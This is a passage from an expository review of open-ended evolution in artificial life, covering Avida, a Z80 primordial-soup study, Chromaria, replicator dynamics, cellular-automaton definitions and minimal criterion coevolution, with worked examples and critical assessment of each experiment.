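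| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, the hardest, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they are equal. A program could earn each reward once in its life, and the rewards multiplied together into what the researchers called its merit. A program that performed all nine operations therefore received processor time $2^{25}$ times, or about 34 million times, as fast as a program of the same length that performed none. Its expected rate of reproduction was

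$$\text{fitness}=\text{merit}\times\frac{\text{genome length}}{\text{processor time used in a life cycle}}$$

The fraction measures how efficiently the program copies itself, which is the kind of success that counted in Tierra. The designers defined the merit score. Avida's programs copy themselves, but most of the difference between a good program and a bad one can come from the designers' list of rewarded tasks.

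EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded. In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and it never evolved. The researchers also removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler operations, in all 36 possible combinations. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, at least once for every combination, so no particular simpler operation was essential.

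In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them to do so. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler operations. A single mutation completed EQU, but it depended on the mutation just before it, which had stopped the program from performing NAND and cut its fitness by more than half.

The experiment shows that complex abilities can evolve from simpler ones when the simpler ones are also useful. It doesn't show that self-copying programs will keep finding new abilities, because the designers built the drive towards complexity into the nine rewards, as Taylor points out. Once a program performs all nine operations, it can gain only by copying itself more efficiently. The populations rewarded only for EQU tended to evolve smaller genomes and shorter generations, as Tierra's programs did when selection favoured short programs.

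In Lee Spector's autoconstructive evolution, which dates from the early 2000s, programs also construct their own children, but their scores on a problem set by the designer still determine which ones become parents. Spector wanted the methods of producing variation to evolve along with the solutions, so that a programmer would not have to choose them.

### The digital primordial soup

Tierra and Avida both start from a program that a person wrote. In experiments with digital "primordial soups", self-copying programs have emerged from random code with no fitness function. This happened in a few models from the 1990s and in a 2024 study by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. These results contradict Taylor's 2014 view that every virtual evolutionary system needs a designed ancestor.

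In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added problems for the programs to solve. They filled a world with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. The world has 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial for programs to calculate, such as $2n$, $n^2+n$ or $n^3$. The Z80 has no multiply instruction, so programs have to calculate squares and cubes by repeated addition.

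In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random. The software then picks pairs of programs and tests the first of each pair on three inputs. The result sets the probability that the pair interacts:

$$p=\begin{cases}1-0.3\,\dfrac{k}{512} & \text{if all three answers are correct}\\[4pt] 0.3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *k* is the average number of steps the program took, up to a maximum of 512. A correct program therefore interacts at least 70% of the time, and an incorrect one 30% of the time. The partner is usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it can come from any niche.

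To make two programs interact, the software joins them into a single 64-byte memory, runs the code from the beginning, and splits the result back into two halves. A program reproduces only if running the code writes that program over its partner, because the software itself copies nothing. A program that solves the polynomial gets more chances to interact, but these don't help it reproduce if it cannot copy itself, and a program that can will eventually overwrite it.

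Self-copying programs consistently evolved within a million rounds. The first ones to spread copied themselves two bytes at a time through a long chain of paired instructions. The chain filled all 32 bytes and left no room for anything else, so the number of solved problems fell as these programs took over. Some later programs used a single Z80 instruction to copy a whole block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for reproduction and could use the rest for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems rose again as they spread.

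The compact copiers also took over when the researchers removed the problems, because mutations were less likely to break them, but they took longer. Fewer interactions cannot explain the delay, since every selected pair interacted in those runs. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and its closest relatives, the programs evolved another compact method, a loop that copied one byte at a time. This loop consistently took over when there were problems to solve, but without them its takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The designers' test therefore changed how the programs reproduced, although it rewarded only arithmetic.

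Most programs responded to the penalty for slow answers by halting as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs halted early only when one processor register was not zero, a behavior that nobody had specified. During the test, that register held the input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. It always held zero during reproduction, so these programs did not halt early then.

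The programs needed exchange between niches to solve the harder problems. Without it, they solved only linear polynomials. When the researchers gave the whole population a single problem, it never solved one harder than the 15 easiest, even when they also rewarded partly correct answers. This agrees with the Avida result that EQU never evolved when it was the only operation rewarded.

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the software did the copying. It overwrote the partner with an exact copy of the first program, and everything else stayed the same. They ran each version 2,000 times:

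| Problems | Solved when programs copy themselves | Solved when the software copies them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | in the large majority of runs | in the large majority of runs |
| 10 quadratic | in about 50–60% of runs | in over 96% of runs, on average |
| 4 cubic | in 3.8–7.0% of runs | in 21.0–30.8% of runs |

Taking self-copying away made the populations better at solving hard problems. Programs no longer had to spend bytes on reproduction, and every child was an exact copy. But self-copying made the routes to a solution more varied. Lineages that solved a given problem came from several earlier niches under self-copying, whereas under software copying they had usually passed through the same one. This held at every mutation rate the researchers tried. Their method shows which niches a lineage had passed through, but it doesn't show where the useful code came from.

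This is close to the removal test needed to check a claim of necessity, but it measures success at fixed problems instead of continuing novelty. Neither version is open-ended, since there are only 32 problems and no program can grow beyond 32 bytes. The more varied routes might matter in a world with no fixed list of problems, but we can't tell from this experiment.

### Is self-copying necessary?

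Ray assumes that whatever makes the copies also sets the standard of success. Avida and the 2026 soup are exceptions, because their programs copy themselves but a designer's test affects how often they can. Geb, which passed Channon's test, is also an exception, because its software copies the agents but nobody scores them. Software also does the copying in Chromaria, Soros and Stanley's artificial world. Ray's algae don't support the assumption either, because predation would change what it takes to succeed even if something else copied the algae.

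Self-copying allows the method of reproduction to evolve, as it did with Tierra's three-instruction loop and the soup's change to compact copying. In another example, Tierra's parasites copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code between programs, and Ray found that evolution could then continue with mutation switched off. Self-copying is more plausibly necessary if open-ended evolution means continuing improvement in the capacity to evolve, which is one of the kinds that Packard and colleagues list. But none of these worlds has shown such improvement continuing indefinitely.

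Taylor objects that self-copying does not by itself give organisms new ways to interact. Ray expected programs to find new ways to exploit one another, but they can do so only if the world allows it. In Tierra, a program can search a neighbour's code for a pattern and can read or run that code. Parasitism, resistance and hyperparasitism all depend on these abilities, which Ray built into the language. A program can't take instructions away from a neighbour to build its own child, and it has no need to, because the system supplies new ones. So programs never compete for the material they are made of, and food chains cannot evolve.

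Miconi raised another objection in 2008, arguing that even when organisms reproduce themselves, the programmer always has to design some part of the process in advance. In Tierra, for example, a program copies its instructions, but the system supplies the child's processor, including its registers and its pointer to the next instruction. None of that can evolve unless a designer provides for it. The same is true of the soup. Nobody wrote its copying programs, but the Z80's designers had provided an instruction that copies blocks of memory, and the software sets where one program ends and the next begins.

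Taylor replies that how much a programmer must design depends on how the world represents its organisms. In most worlds, the software keeps track of each organism and applies special rules to it. Taylor proposes instead that organisms should be fully embodied, meaning made only of parts that obey the general laws of their world. The software then couldn't pick out an organism and copy it, so an organism could reproduce only by copying itself, and every part of that process could evolve.

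This answers Miconi's point about reproduction, although a programmer still has to write the laws, and those laws limit what can evolve. It also explains why someone who wants evolution without built-in restrictions would want self-copying. It does not establish that open-ended evolution requires self-copying, because a world can have some fixed parts and still keep producing novelty in its other parts.

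Only two of the systems Taylor reviewed had fully embodied organisms: Barricelli's world of reproducing numbers and John von Neumann's design from the 1940s and 1950s for a machine that builds copies of itself. Neither led to open-ended evolution. In both, small disturbances from the surroundings easily damaged the organisms, because a fully embodied organism has no protected block of memory like those in Tierra and must maintain its own structure long enough to reproduce.

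## Interaction between organisms and the Chromaria experiment

A population of self-replicating organisms can still stop evolving once its members are as well adapted as their surroundings allow. Interaction might prevent this, because each organism is part of the others' surroundings. Taylor, in *Exploring the concept of openended evolution*, calls this mutual dependence "connectedness". For example, organisms might eat one another, send signals, or alter their shared environment.

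A new organism can make life harder for existing ones, as parasites did in Tierra. It can also make a new way of life possible. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees, as Soros and Stanley point out in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World* (2014). The difference matters because a population can respond to a changed threat by going back to something it did before.

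### A standard that moves in a circle

The replicator equation, a basic tool of evolutionary game theory, shows how this can happen. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write it as

$$\dot{x}_i=x_i\,(\pi_i-\langle\pi\rangle)$$

Here $x_i$ is the fraction of the population of type *i*, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that fraction changes, $\pi_i$ is the type's fitness and $\langle\pi\rangle$ is the population's average fitness. A type spreads when it is fitter than average and declines when it is less fit. If every type's fitness is fixed, the fittest type takes over and change stops. But a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are.

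*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the example of a lizard species with three types of male. Blue-throated males each defend a small territory with about one female. Orange-throated males are more aggressive and hold large territories with several females, so they spread when most males are blue. Yellow-striped males look like receptive females, which helps them sneak matings in orange males' territories, but blue males guard their mates too closely for this to work. Each type therefore beats one of the other two and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

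Suppose that an encounter is worth 2 to a male who meets the type he beats, 1 if he meets his own type, and 0 if he meets the type that beats him. (These numbers are invented.) The fitness of each type is then

$$\pi_O=x_O+2x_B,\qquad \pi_Y=x_Y+2x_O,\qquad \pi_B=x_B+2x_Y$$

and the average is always 1. Start with 60% blue, 30% orange and 10% yellow males. Orange has a fitness of 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, so its share grows at a rate of 0.3 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.15. Blue has a fitness of 0.8 and its share falls at a rate of 0.12, while yellow has a fitness of 0.7 and its share falls at a rate of 0.03. Once orange is common, yellow starts to spread, and once yellow is common, blue recovers. The population passes through these three states and then returns to the first:

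| Blue | Orange | Yellow | Fitness of blue | Fitness of orange | Fitness of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The fitness of blue males almost doubles and then falls again, although the blue males themselves stay the same. A general result in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026) implies that the product of the three shares never changes in this game, so it stays at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. The population therefore cycles forever, because the product would be zero if any type died out and about 0.037 if the shares settled at equal values.

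This kind of cycle continues endlessly only if beating another type is worth exactly 2. If it is worth more, the population spirals in towards equal shares, and if it is worth less, the swings grow until only one type is left. With more types, the replicator equation can also produce chaos, in which the mixture never exactly repeats.

But even a chaotic population only produces new mixtures of the same types. The equation rules out new types because a type with a share of zero has a growth rate of zero, which is why Traulsen and Hauert call such dynamics "non-innovative". If only three types were possible, adding mutation could only bring back a type that had been lost. A standard that keeps shifting is therefore not enough for open-ended evolution. Some of the changes must also make possible something that was impossible before.

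### The four conditions

Soros and Stanley included a requirement of this kind in a list of four conditions. They hypothesised that open-ended evolution needs all of them:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must be nontrivial.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create novel opportunities to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals must themselves decide how and where they interact with the world.
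4. The potential size and complexity of individuals' phenotypes must be unbounded in principle.

The minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test that stops a population from degenerating into trivial forms. On Earth, according to Soros and Stanley, the criterion is to develop and maintain a working reproductive apparatus. They think a criterion can be too easy or too demanding, and they later worked with Nick Cheney to study how strict it should be. Evolution has to start from an individual that already meets the criterion, since otherwise no individual could reproduce.

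Evolution has to create new opportunities itself because no designer could think of an endless series of tasks. Soros and Stanley add that some worlds may allow too little interaction between organisms for this to happen. For example, if predators catch prey simply by bumping into them, there may be few new ways to hunt or to escape.

Individuals have to choose their own interactions to find these opportunities. If the software decided where each individual went, its programmer would need to know in advance which opportunities would evolve. The last condition leaves room for complexity to grow. Soros and Stanley accept that any real world eventually runs out of space, but they want the limit to come from the world and not from the way the software represents organisms.

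Soros and Stanley do not list competition as a requirement. An individual that meets the criterion may reproduce regardless of how well the others do. They also explicitly allow the system to create the offspring, so organisms do not have to copy themselves. By contrast, the first of Taylor's five requirements is that individuals reproduce robustly.

Soros and Stanley's four conditions don't mention fitness. They argue that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so a score that ranks individuals may eliminate the ancestors of something interesting. They regard fitness in nature as a by-product of the minimal criterion. Their argument against ranking still leaves a designer free to write the criterion. They also leave open whether the four conditions are sufficient.

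The conditions imply that evolution will stall both in Avida's programs under the nine logic rewards and in the grazers on their walled plots, because the opportunities in both worlds are fixed from the start.

### How Chromaria works

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria to meet all four conditions while differing from Earth as much as possible. It is a flat world, 1,000 units on each side, with a white background and brightly coloured borders. Its creatures, the Chromarians, are coloured shapes that look for a place to plant themselves. Each Chromarian's genome contains two evolving networks. One draws the body, including its outline and the colour of every pixel, and the other sets up to 30,448 connections in a neural network that controls movement.

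A Chromarian's life goes like this:

1. The software places the newborn at the centre of the world and gives it up to 200 time steps.
2. At each step, the controller receives the colours in a 10-by-10 field of sensors at the front of the body, along with a compass heading. It then turns the creature, moves it forward or plants it.
3. The creature has one attempt at planting. The attempt fails if the creature is still close to where it was born, or if its colours don't match the colours its sensors detect.
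4. If the attempt fails, the software removes the creature. If it succeeds, the creature never moves again, its body becomes part of the landscape and it joins a queue of parents.

To check the match, the software sorts every pixel of the body into one of eight colours (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta) and does the same for the sensor field. It then compares the share of each colour in the body, $b_k$, with its share in the sensor field, $s_k$. The creature may plant if

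$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}|b_k-s_k|<1$$

A creature in Chromaria can plant if its colours overlap with the ground's by more than half. Each set of colour shares adds up to 1, so the total difference between the two sets can be at most 2, and it must be below 1 for the creature to pass. A body that is 60% blue and 40% magenta can therefore plant on pure blue ground, because the differences add up to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Soros and Stanley describe the limit as a difference of 12.5%, or one part in eight, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

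The parent queue holds at most 100 creatures. The software takes the next parent in line, makes a mutated copy of its genome and releases the offspring at the centre. When it reaches the end of the queue, it starts again from the beginning. If the offspring plants successfully, it joins the queue just ahead of its parent, so every creature already there has a turn before it. When the queue is full, each newcomer displaces the oldest member, whose body stays in the world.

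Chromaria has no predators, and the software never ranks the creatures that pass. Natural selection still occurs, because a lineage fills more of the 100 places if its offspring plant themselves more reliably.

New opportunities arise because Chromarians can plant themselves on one another. At first, the only suitable places are along the borders. A creature that settles there with a patch of green on its body creates a place where greener creatures can settle, and their bodies may suit creatures of another colour. Opportunities can also disappear, since sensors detect only the newest body where several overlap.

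### Creatures that cannot sense one another

The 2014 experiment tested one of the conditions, that evolution must create new opportunities. In the control version, Chromarians could sense the borders and the background but not one another. The planting rule uses only what the sensors detect, so bodies no longer counted as places to plant, and the opportunities stayed the same throughout.

Soros and Stanley used two starting creatures. They bred the bodies by hand and used novelty search to find controllers that could plant. One creature could plant in a magenta and blue border, and the other in a cyan and blue one. For each creature, they ran the standard and control versions five times each, and every run lasted 50,000 reproductions.

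In all ten standard runs, the population spread beyond its original places and diversified in colour. This happened in none of the control runs. In the magenta world, the standard runs typically ended with creatures planted in rings. Mostly black Chromarians, which were absent at the start, tended to surround the middle.

To measure the difference, Soros and Stanley recorded each creature's position ten times, at intervals of 20 steps. They then calculated how much the positions varied between creatures at each of those moments, and averaged the results. The table gives the mean variance, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

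| World | Creatures sense one another | Creatures do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 1,272.9 (465.4) | 379.8 (96.4) |
| Magenta and blue | 1,579.4 (123.8) | 625.3 (114.8) |

Five runs per version is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. In the magenta world it is about eight times the standard deviation between runs. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used only two starting creatures in two similar worlds, which is too few to estimate how often other starting points would give the same result.

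The measure is a more serious problem. Variance in position shows how widely the creatures' paths spread out, so it can't grow indefinitely in a world of fixed size. Its square root, the typical spread, was about 40 units in the standard magenta runs and 25 in the controls. The published figure is also a single number for each version, so it doesn't show whether variety was still growing after 50,000 reproductions or had levelled off long before. A population could reach a high variance by spreading across the map once and then stopping.

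Part of the result was inevitable, because creatures that can plant only along the borders will not fill the rest of the world. The more informative finding is that the standard populations used the new planting places and evolved colours that were absent at the start. The control also removed both those places and the creatures' ability to see one another while moving. Letting them see bodies but not plant on them would have separated the two effects.

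In the Chromaria experiment, creatures that provided opportunities for one another produced much more variety than creatures that didn't. Soros and Stanley concluded that new opportunities are necessary for open-ended evolution, but this is too strong. They describe the standard runs as giving only "initial hints" of open-ended dynamics, so they did not remove such opportunities from a system known to be open-ended. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) describes a larger set of Chromaria experiments designed to test the hypothesised conditions.

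Chromaria is also weak support for endogenous fitness, because its designers wrote the rule that decides who reproduces. Soros and Stanley compare this rule to the need for a reproductive apparatus on Earth, but nobody imposed that need from outside. An organism without a working apparatus leaves no offspring. In Chromaria, the software could copy a creature that fails to match its surroundings, but the rule prevents it. The creatures do determine where the rule can be met, because their bodies supply the colours. The variety in the standard runs therefore arose under designer-set fitness, and the system did all the copying. If a longer run of Chromaria turned out to be open-ended, it would be a counterexample to the claim that endogenous fitness is necessary.

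### Rules that depend on the system's own state

A more abstract argument for a changing standard starts from the fact that any finite system with a fixed, deterministic rule must eventually repeat itself. A row of *w* cells, each containing 0 or 1, has only $2^w$ possible states. After at most that many steps, it returns to an earlier state and then repeats the states that followed it.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) use this limit to define open-ended evolution. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment". The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules it follows, go longer without repeating than an isolated system of the same size could. It shows innovation if no fixed rule could have produced its sequence of states. They call it open-ended if it shows both.

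They tested these definitions on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update together. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 256 possible rules. Adams and colleagues let the organism's rule change at every step in one of three ways:

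- It depended on the organism's state and current rule and on the environment's state. If a pattern was at least as common in the organism as in the environment, the output for that pattern flipped.
- It depended only on the environment's state.
- It changed at random.

The table shows how often the organism was open-ended when, in the version that depends on both, the environment was as wide as the organism:

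| Width of organism | Organism and environment | Environment only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 4 | 0.38% | 11.54% | 1.05% |
| 5 | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.27% | 0.0052% |
| 7 | 1.06% | 0.7% | 0.00047% |

Rules that depended on the organism's own state did better only at organism width 7, and only slightly. Adams and colleagues prefer them because they work better in larger systems. With an environment two and a half times as wide as the organism, 5.34% of cases were open-ended at width 7. When the rule depended on the environment alone, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended cases at width 8 or above. But that version needed an environment of exactly eight cells, so that each of its 256 states could select one of the 256 rules. A different way of selecting rules might have worked better for larger organisms.

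The model has no reproduction, selection or fitness, and its organism never affects its environment. Its standard of novelty is also low, since a chaotic mixture of the same few types would meet it by not repeating. For evolution, the model is at most a reason to prefer a fitness standard that changes with the population. A designer's score can also change with the population, as it did in Hillis's sorting contest.

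*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* extends the idea to networks of 100 on-off switches. Its measure rises when a network keeps settling into different long-lasting cycles. The study concludes that dependence on the system's state is necessary but not sufficient. The necessity is partly built into the measure, because a network with fixed rules ends up in a single cycle and so scores close to zero. In sparsely connected networks that updated all their switches together, changing between sets of rules at random worked best. The measure also cannot distinguish useful from useless novelty.

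The same study builds on a proof about undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, call a system adapted at time *t* if its state $M_t$ contains nearly all the information needed to describe its environment *E*:

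$$K(E\mid M_t)\le\varepsilon$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that can produce *E* from $M_t$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number of bits. They define strong open-ended evolution as complexity that keeps reaching new highs without falling far back. Their complexity measures give low values to both random and regular strings.

They prove that if a system of this kind keeps becoming adapted, no algorithm can compute the times at which it does so. If one could, the algorithm and the number *i* would together describe the *i*th of these times. The algorithm's length is fixed, and for infinitely many values *i* is a random number, which adds almost no complexity. The complexity of a state closely follows that of the time at which it occurs, so the system would keep returning to simple states, which strong open-ended evolution does not allow.

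The theorem concerns prediction and applies only to systems with infinitely many possible states. In the theorem, adaptation means having information about the environment, whether or not that information helps anything reproduce. The theorem therefore doesn't show that open-ended evolution needs endogenous fitness.

The example of strong open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give involves no interaction between organisms. It comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin and has a single evolving program. In their version, the program's score is how long it runs before it stops, and at each step the longest-running program within a few mutations replaces it. No computer could carry this out, because it would have to solve the halting problem. Mathematically, though, the program meets their definition even though the scoring rule never changes, because there is always a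 longer-running program to find.

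## Minimal criteria in place of competition

The minimal criterion in the first of Soros and Stanley's four conditions is a pass-or-fail test applied to each individual without comparing it with the others, and passing easily gives no advantage over passing narrowly.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) traces the idea to a 2010 paper by Joel Lehman and Stanley about a weakness of novelty search. Novelty search works well for robots in a closed maze, where they can behave in only a limited number of ways. If the robots can leave the maze, they can keep finding new places to wander outside it, and the search rewards that instead of exploring the maze. Lehman and Stanley proposed that only individuals with some minimal competence, such as staying inside the maze, should be eligible for selection. Their method still ranked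 eligible individuals by novelty to choose parents, whereas in Chromaria the minimal criterion replaced ranking altogether.

### Ten grazers under two rules

Suppose that ten grazers in the invented sugar world feed alone, and the software then fills ten places in the next generation. Under truncation selection, a common form of ranking, the software copies only a fixed top share of the population, in this case the top two grazers, five times each. Under a minimal criterion of 10 units of sugar, seven grazers pass, and the software picks one of the seven at random as the parent of each child.

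| Grazers | Sugar gathered | Children each, truncation selection | Expected children each, minimal criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 40, 33 | 5 | 1.4 |
| C, D, E, F, G | 21, 19, 16, 14, 12 | 0 | 1.4 |
| H, I, J | 9, 6, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation selection still picks A and B whether every grazer gathers twice as much or a tenth as much. Under the criterion, nine grazers pass when gathering doubles, but none pass when it falls to a tenth, and the population dies out.

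Suppose G gathers so little because it has begun to dig for roots, which it does badly. Its descendants might become good at digging, but truncation selection removes G before it can reproduce. Under the minimal criterion, G has the same chance of reproducing as A. Soros and colleagues favour minimal criteria because they let through innovations that bring no immediate benefit.

A minimal criterion is stricter than a ranking in one way, because an individual that fails it cannot reproduce at all. Soros and Stanley point out that in most evolutionary algorithms even the worst individual has some small chance of reproducing.

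### Why natural selection remains

A and G have the same expected number of children once they have passed, but they may not be equally likely to pass. Harvests depend partly on luck. Suppose that A's descendants inherit its way of feeding and pass 90% of the time, while G's descendants pass 60% of the time. In a large population, the ratio between the two lineages after *t* generations is on average

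$$\frac{n_A(t)}{n_G(t)}=\frac{n_A(0)}{n_G(0)}\left(\frac{p_A}{p_G}\right)^t$$

where *n* is the size of a lineage and *p* is its chance of passing. A's lineage gains on G's by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every generation. If they start equal, A's lineage is about 58 times as large after ten generations. This is natural selection in Lewontin's sense, with the chance of passing as fitness, although nobody ranked the grazers.

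The lineages also still compete, because the next generation has only ten places and each child of A takes one that a child of G might have had. Chromaria's limited parent queue has the same effect, although Soros and colleagues deliberately left explicit competition out of that world.

A minimal criterion does change how far selection goes. A lineage that already passes 90% of the time can raise its growth by at most a ninth, however much more sugar it evolves to gather. Once nearly all grazers pass, extra sugar makes almost no difference, and the amount gathered can drift up or down by chance. Under truncation selection, gathering more sugar always improves a grazer's chance of being selected.

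This difference disappears if the threshold follows the population. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describes a version of the Genesis platform that rejects any offspring whose metabolic cost is above a threshold. The paper calls the threshold a hard constraint and not a fitness signal, because no selection operator minimises the cost. But the software also adjusts the strictness of its constraints to keep 70–90% of the population viable. If the adjustment holds the share at 80%, the fifth with the highest metabolic cost always fails, however low the whole population's costs become, which is truncation selection with a lenient cutoff. The adjustment seems to matter, since the paper reports that without it evolutionary activity died away in over 90% of runs, up from about 42%.

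### How strict the test should be

Chromaria suits experiments on the strictness of a minimal criterion because researchers can change how closely a creature's colours must match the ground. Soros and colleagues required a match of 95% in ten runs, 87.5% in twenty and 75% in ten. In ten control runs, every creature had an offspring whatever it did. Each of the 50 runs began with the same creature and lasted 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days.

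These percentages sound stricter than they are, since the 87.5% of the 2014 experiment required only that the overlap exceed half. If the other settings convert the same way, 95% requires an overlap of more than four-fifths, and 75% excludes only creatures that share no colour with the ground. Even the most forgiving test was not trivial, because a creature had to move away from its parent and then try to plant. Newborns now started on top of their parents, whose colours they largely shared, so the software rejected any attempt to plant in the first 25 time steps.

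The researchers could not use activity statistics, because no genotype has an advantage when every creature reproduces. Instead, every 250 reproductions, they sorted the creatures in the parent queue into 216 bins by the amounts of red, green and blue in their bodies, and counted the separate clusters that the filled bins formed. A single cluster can mean that the creatures are all alike or that they fill every bin, so the researchers also counted the bins filled over the whole run.

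| Match required | Average number of clusters | Bins filled, out of 216 | Success at planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.34 | 51 | roughly doubled |
| 87.5% | 2.24 | 178.5 | roughly doubled |
| 75% | 8.59 | 216 | roughly doubled |
| No criterion | 12.16 | 216 | fell to zero |

Under the strict criterion, a mutant had to look much like its magenta and blue ancestors to find a place, so the population stayed close to its original colours. The creatures still evolved useful behaviour, such as turning left at an edge between magenta and blue and then planting on white. Under the moderate criterion, their bodies became more complex, which made the ground harder to interpret, and some creatures started to steer by compass instead. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour.

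Without a criterion, creatures that never tried to plant had as many offspring as those that did. Mutations that damaged the behaviour therefore accumulated, and crashing into walls became common. Eventually no creature tried to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded, and the visible world stopped changing.

Soros and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion, but their experiment doesn't show that selection has to take the form of a pass-or-fail test. The control runs are good evidence that useful behaviour decays when nothing selects for it, and the rise in planting success in the other runs confirms that natural selection was at work there. But the controls removed all selection. A score that ranked creatures by how well they matched the ground might also have preserved planting, and Soros and colleagues did not test one.

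Whether the control runs stagnated also depends on what counts as stagnation. Their landscape froze because only creatures that tried to plant left a body behind, yet by both colour measures the parents were at least as varied as in any other version. That variety had stopped affecting anything in the world, which is a good reason not to call it open-ended evolution, but a measure of variety alone could easily have led to the opposite conclusion. The forgiving runs also filled all 216 bins, the most the measure can count, so it cannot show whether they would have gone on producing anything new.

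Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, found a similar gap between hidden and visible variety in a grid of cells selected only for survival. Each cell has its own small neural network and dies if the network's output falls below a threshold. An empty cell can come to life only with a mutated copy of a living neighbour's network. When each connection had an 80% chance of changing during copying, the networks became very diverse but nearly all the cells settled into one visible state. At 2%, several visible states coexisted but few networks were distinct. Jain and colleagues describe their results as drift under viability selection, not as adaptation, and do not claim to have met any formal criterion for open-ended evolution.

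### Mazes and maze solvers

Chromaria has a single population. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, used two populations that test each other. One consists of mazes and the other of neural networks that steer an agent through a maze. A solver passes if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze passes if at least one current solver can solve it. In outline, the algorithm works like this:

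1. Start with some mazes and solvers that already meet their criteria.
2. Copy a solver with random changes. Keep the new solver as a possible parent if it solves at least one maze.
3. Copy a maze with random changes. Keep the new maze as a possible parent if at least one solver gets through it.
4. Repeat, so that new mazes are available to later solvers and new solvers to later mazes.

The maze criterion excludes impossible mazes, and the solver criterion excludes networks that can't solve any maze. Neither requires the designer to define a good maze. Suppose a mutation adds a wall to a maze, and one solver happens to turn early enough to get round it. The maze survives, and a later solver can qualify by solving that maze, even if it fails on every other. A solver that would have failed the criterion at the start of the run may therefore pass later.

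In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and of successful paths through them. Minimal criterion coevolution did not need a designer to define which differences in behaviour count, or an archive of past behaviours for comparison, as earlier algorithms for producing variety usually do. Later work let the mazes keep growing and applied the method to robots, whose bodies evolved together with their controllers.

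Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, identify two weaknesses. Once a solver has solved a maze, it gains nothing by solving it better, so there is no pressure towards mastery. And a new maze has to be solvable by the solvers that exist now. If a maze is slightly too hard for all of them, the algorithm deletes it, even if one of them could have learned to solve it with a little practice. (POET instead keeps new problems on which current agents score within a set window.)

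Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity can increase in minimal criterion coevolution only through drift. Drift can still increase it a great deal. If the first mazes are about as simple as possible, random changes have more room to add complexity than to remove it. But nothing favours a complex maze over a simple one that also meets the criterion, so complexity may grow slowly this way.

Minimal criteria also do not prevent crowding by themselves. A thousand solvers could all qualify on the same easy maze. Brant and Stanley (2020), in *Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation*, addressed this by limiting resources, which kept the populations diverse without comparing genomes. For example, if only five solvers can qualify on any one maze, a sixth has to solve a different one. A solver that can manage a maze few others can solve therefore has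 an advantage, without the designer having to reward difference directly.

Limited resources also bring back some of the competition that a minimal criterion was supposed to replace. Whether a solver passes now depends on both its own ability and how many others use the same maze. Solvers are still not ranked, but they affect one another's chances of reproducing, so there is ecological interaction among solvers as well as between solvers and mazes.

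### Does a minimal criterion count as endogenous fitness?

One can classify these systems by who wrote the rule for reproduction. Brant and Stanley decided that a solver must solve a maze, and only this rule stops their software from copying solvers that fail. Chromaria's designers could change what evolved by changing one number. By this classification, a minimal criterion is a designer's score with only two values, pass and fail. Either minimal criterion coevolution or Chromaria would then refute the claim that open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness if it turned out to be open-ended.

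The two systems can also be classified by what determines success under the rule. The populations themselves, not the designers, determined which colours spread in Chromaria and which mazes a solver should solve, and the rule does not rank the individuals that pass. This fits Soros and Stanley's view of fitness in nature as a by-product of the minimal criterion. If this is enough for fitness to count as endogenous, then an open-ended version of either system would have endogenous fitness and would not be a counterexample to the claim that open-ended evolution requires it.

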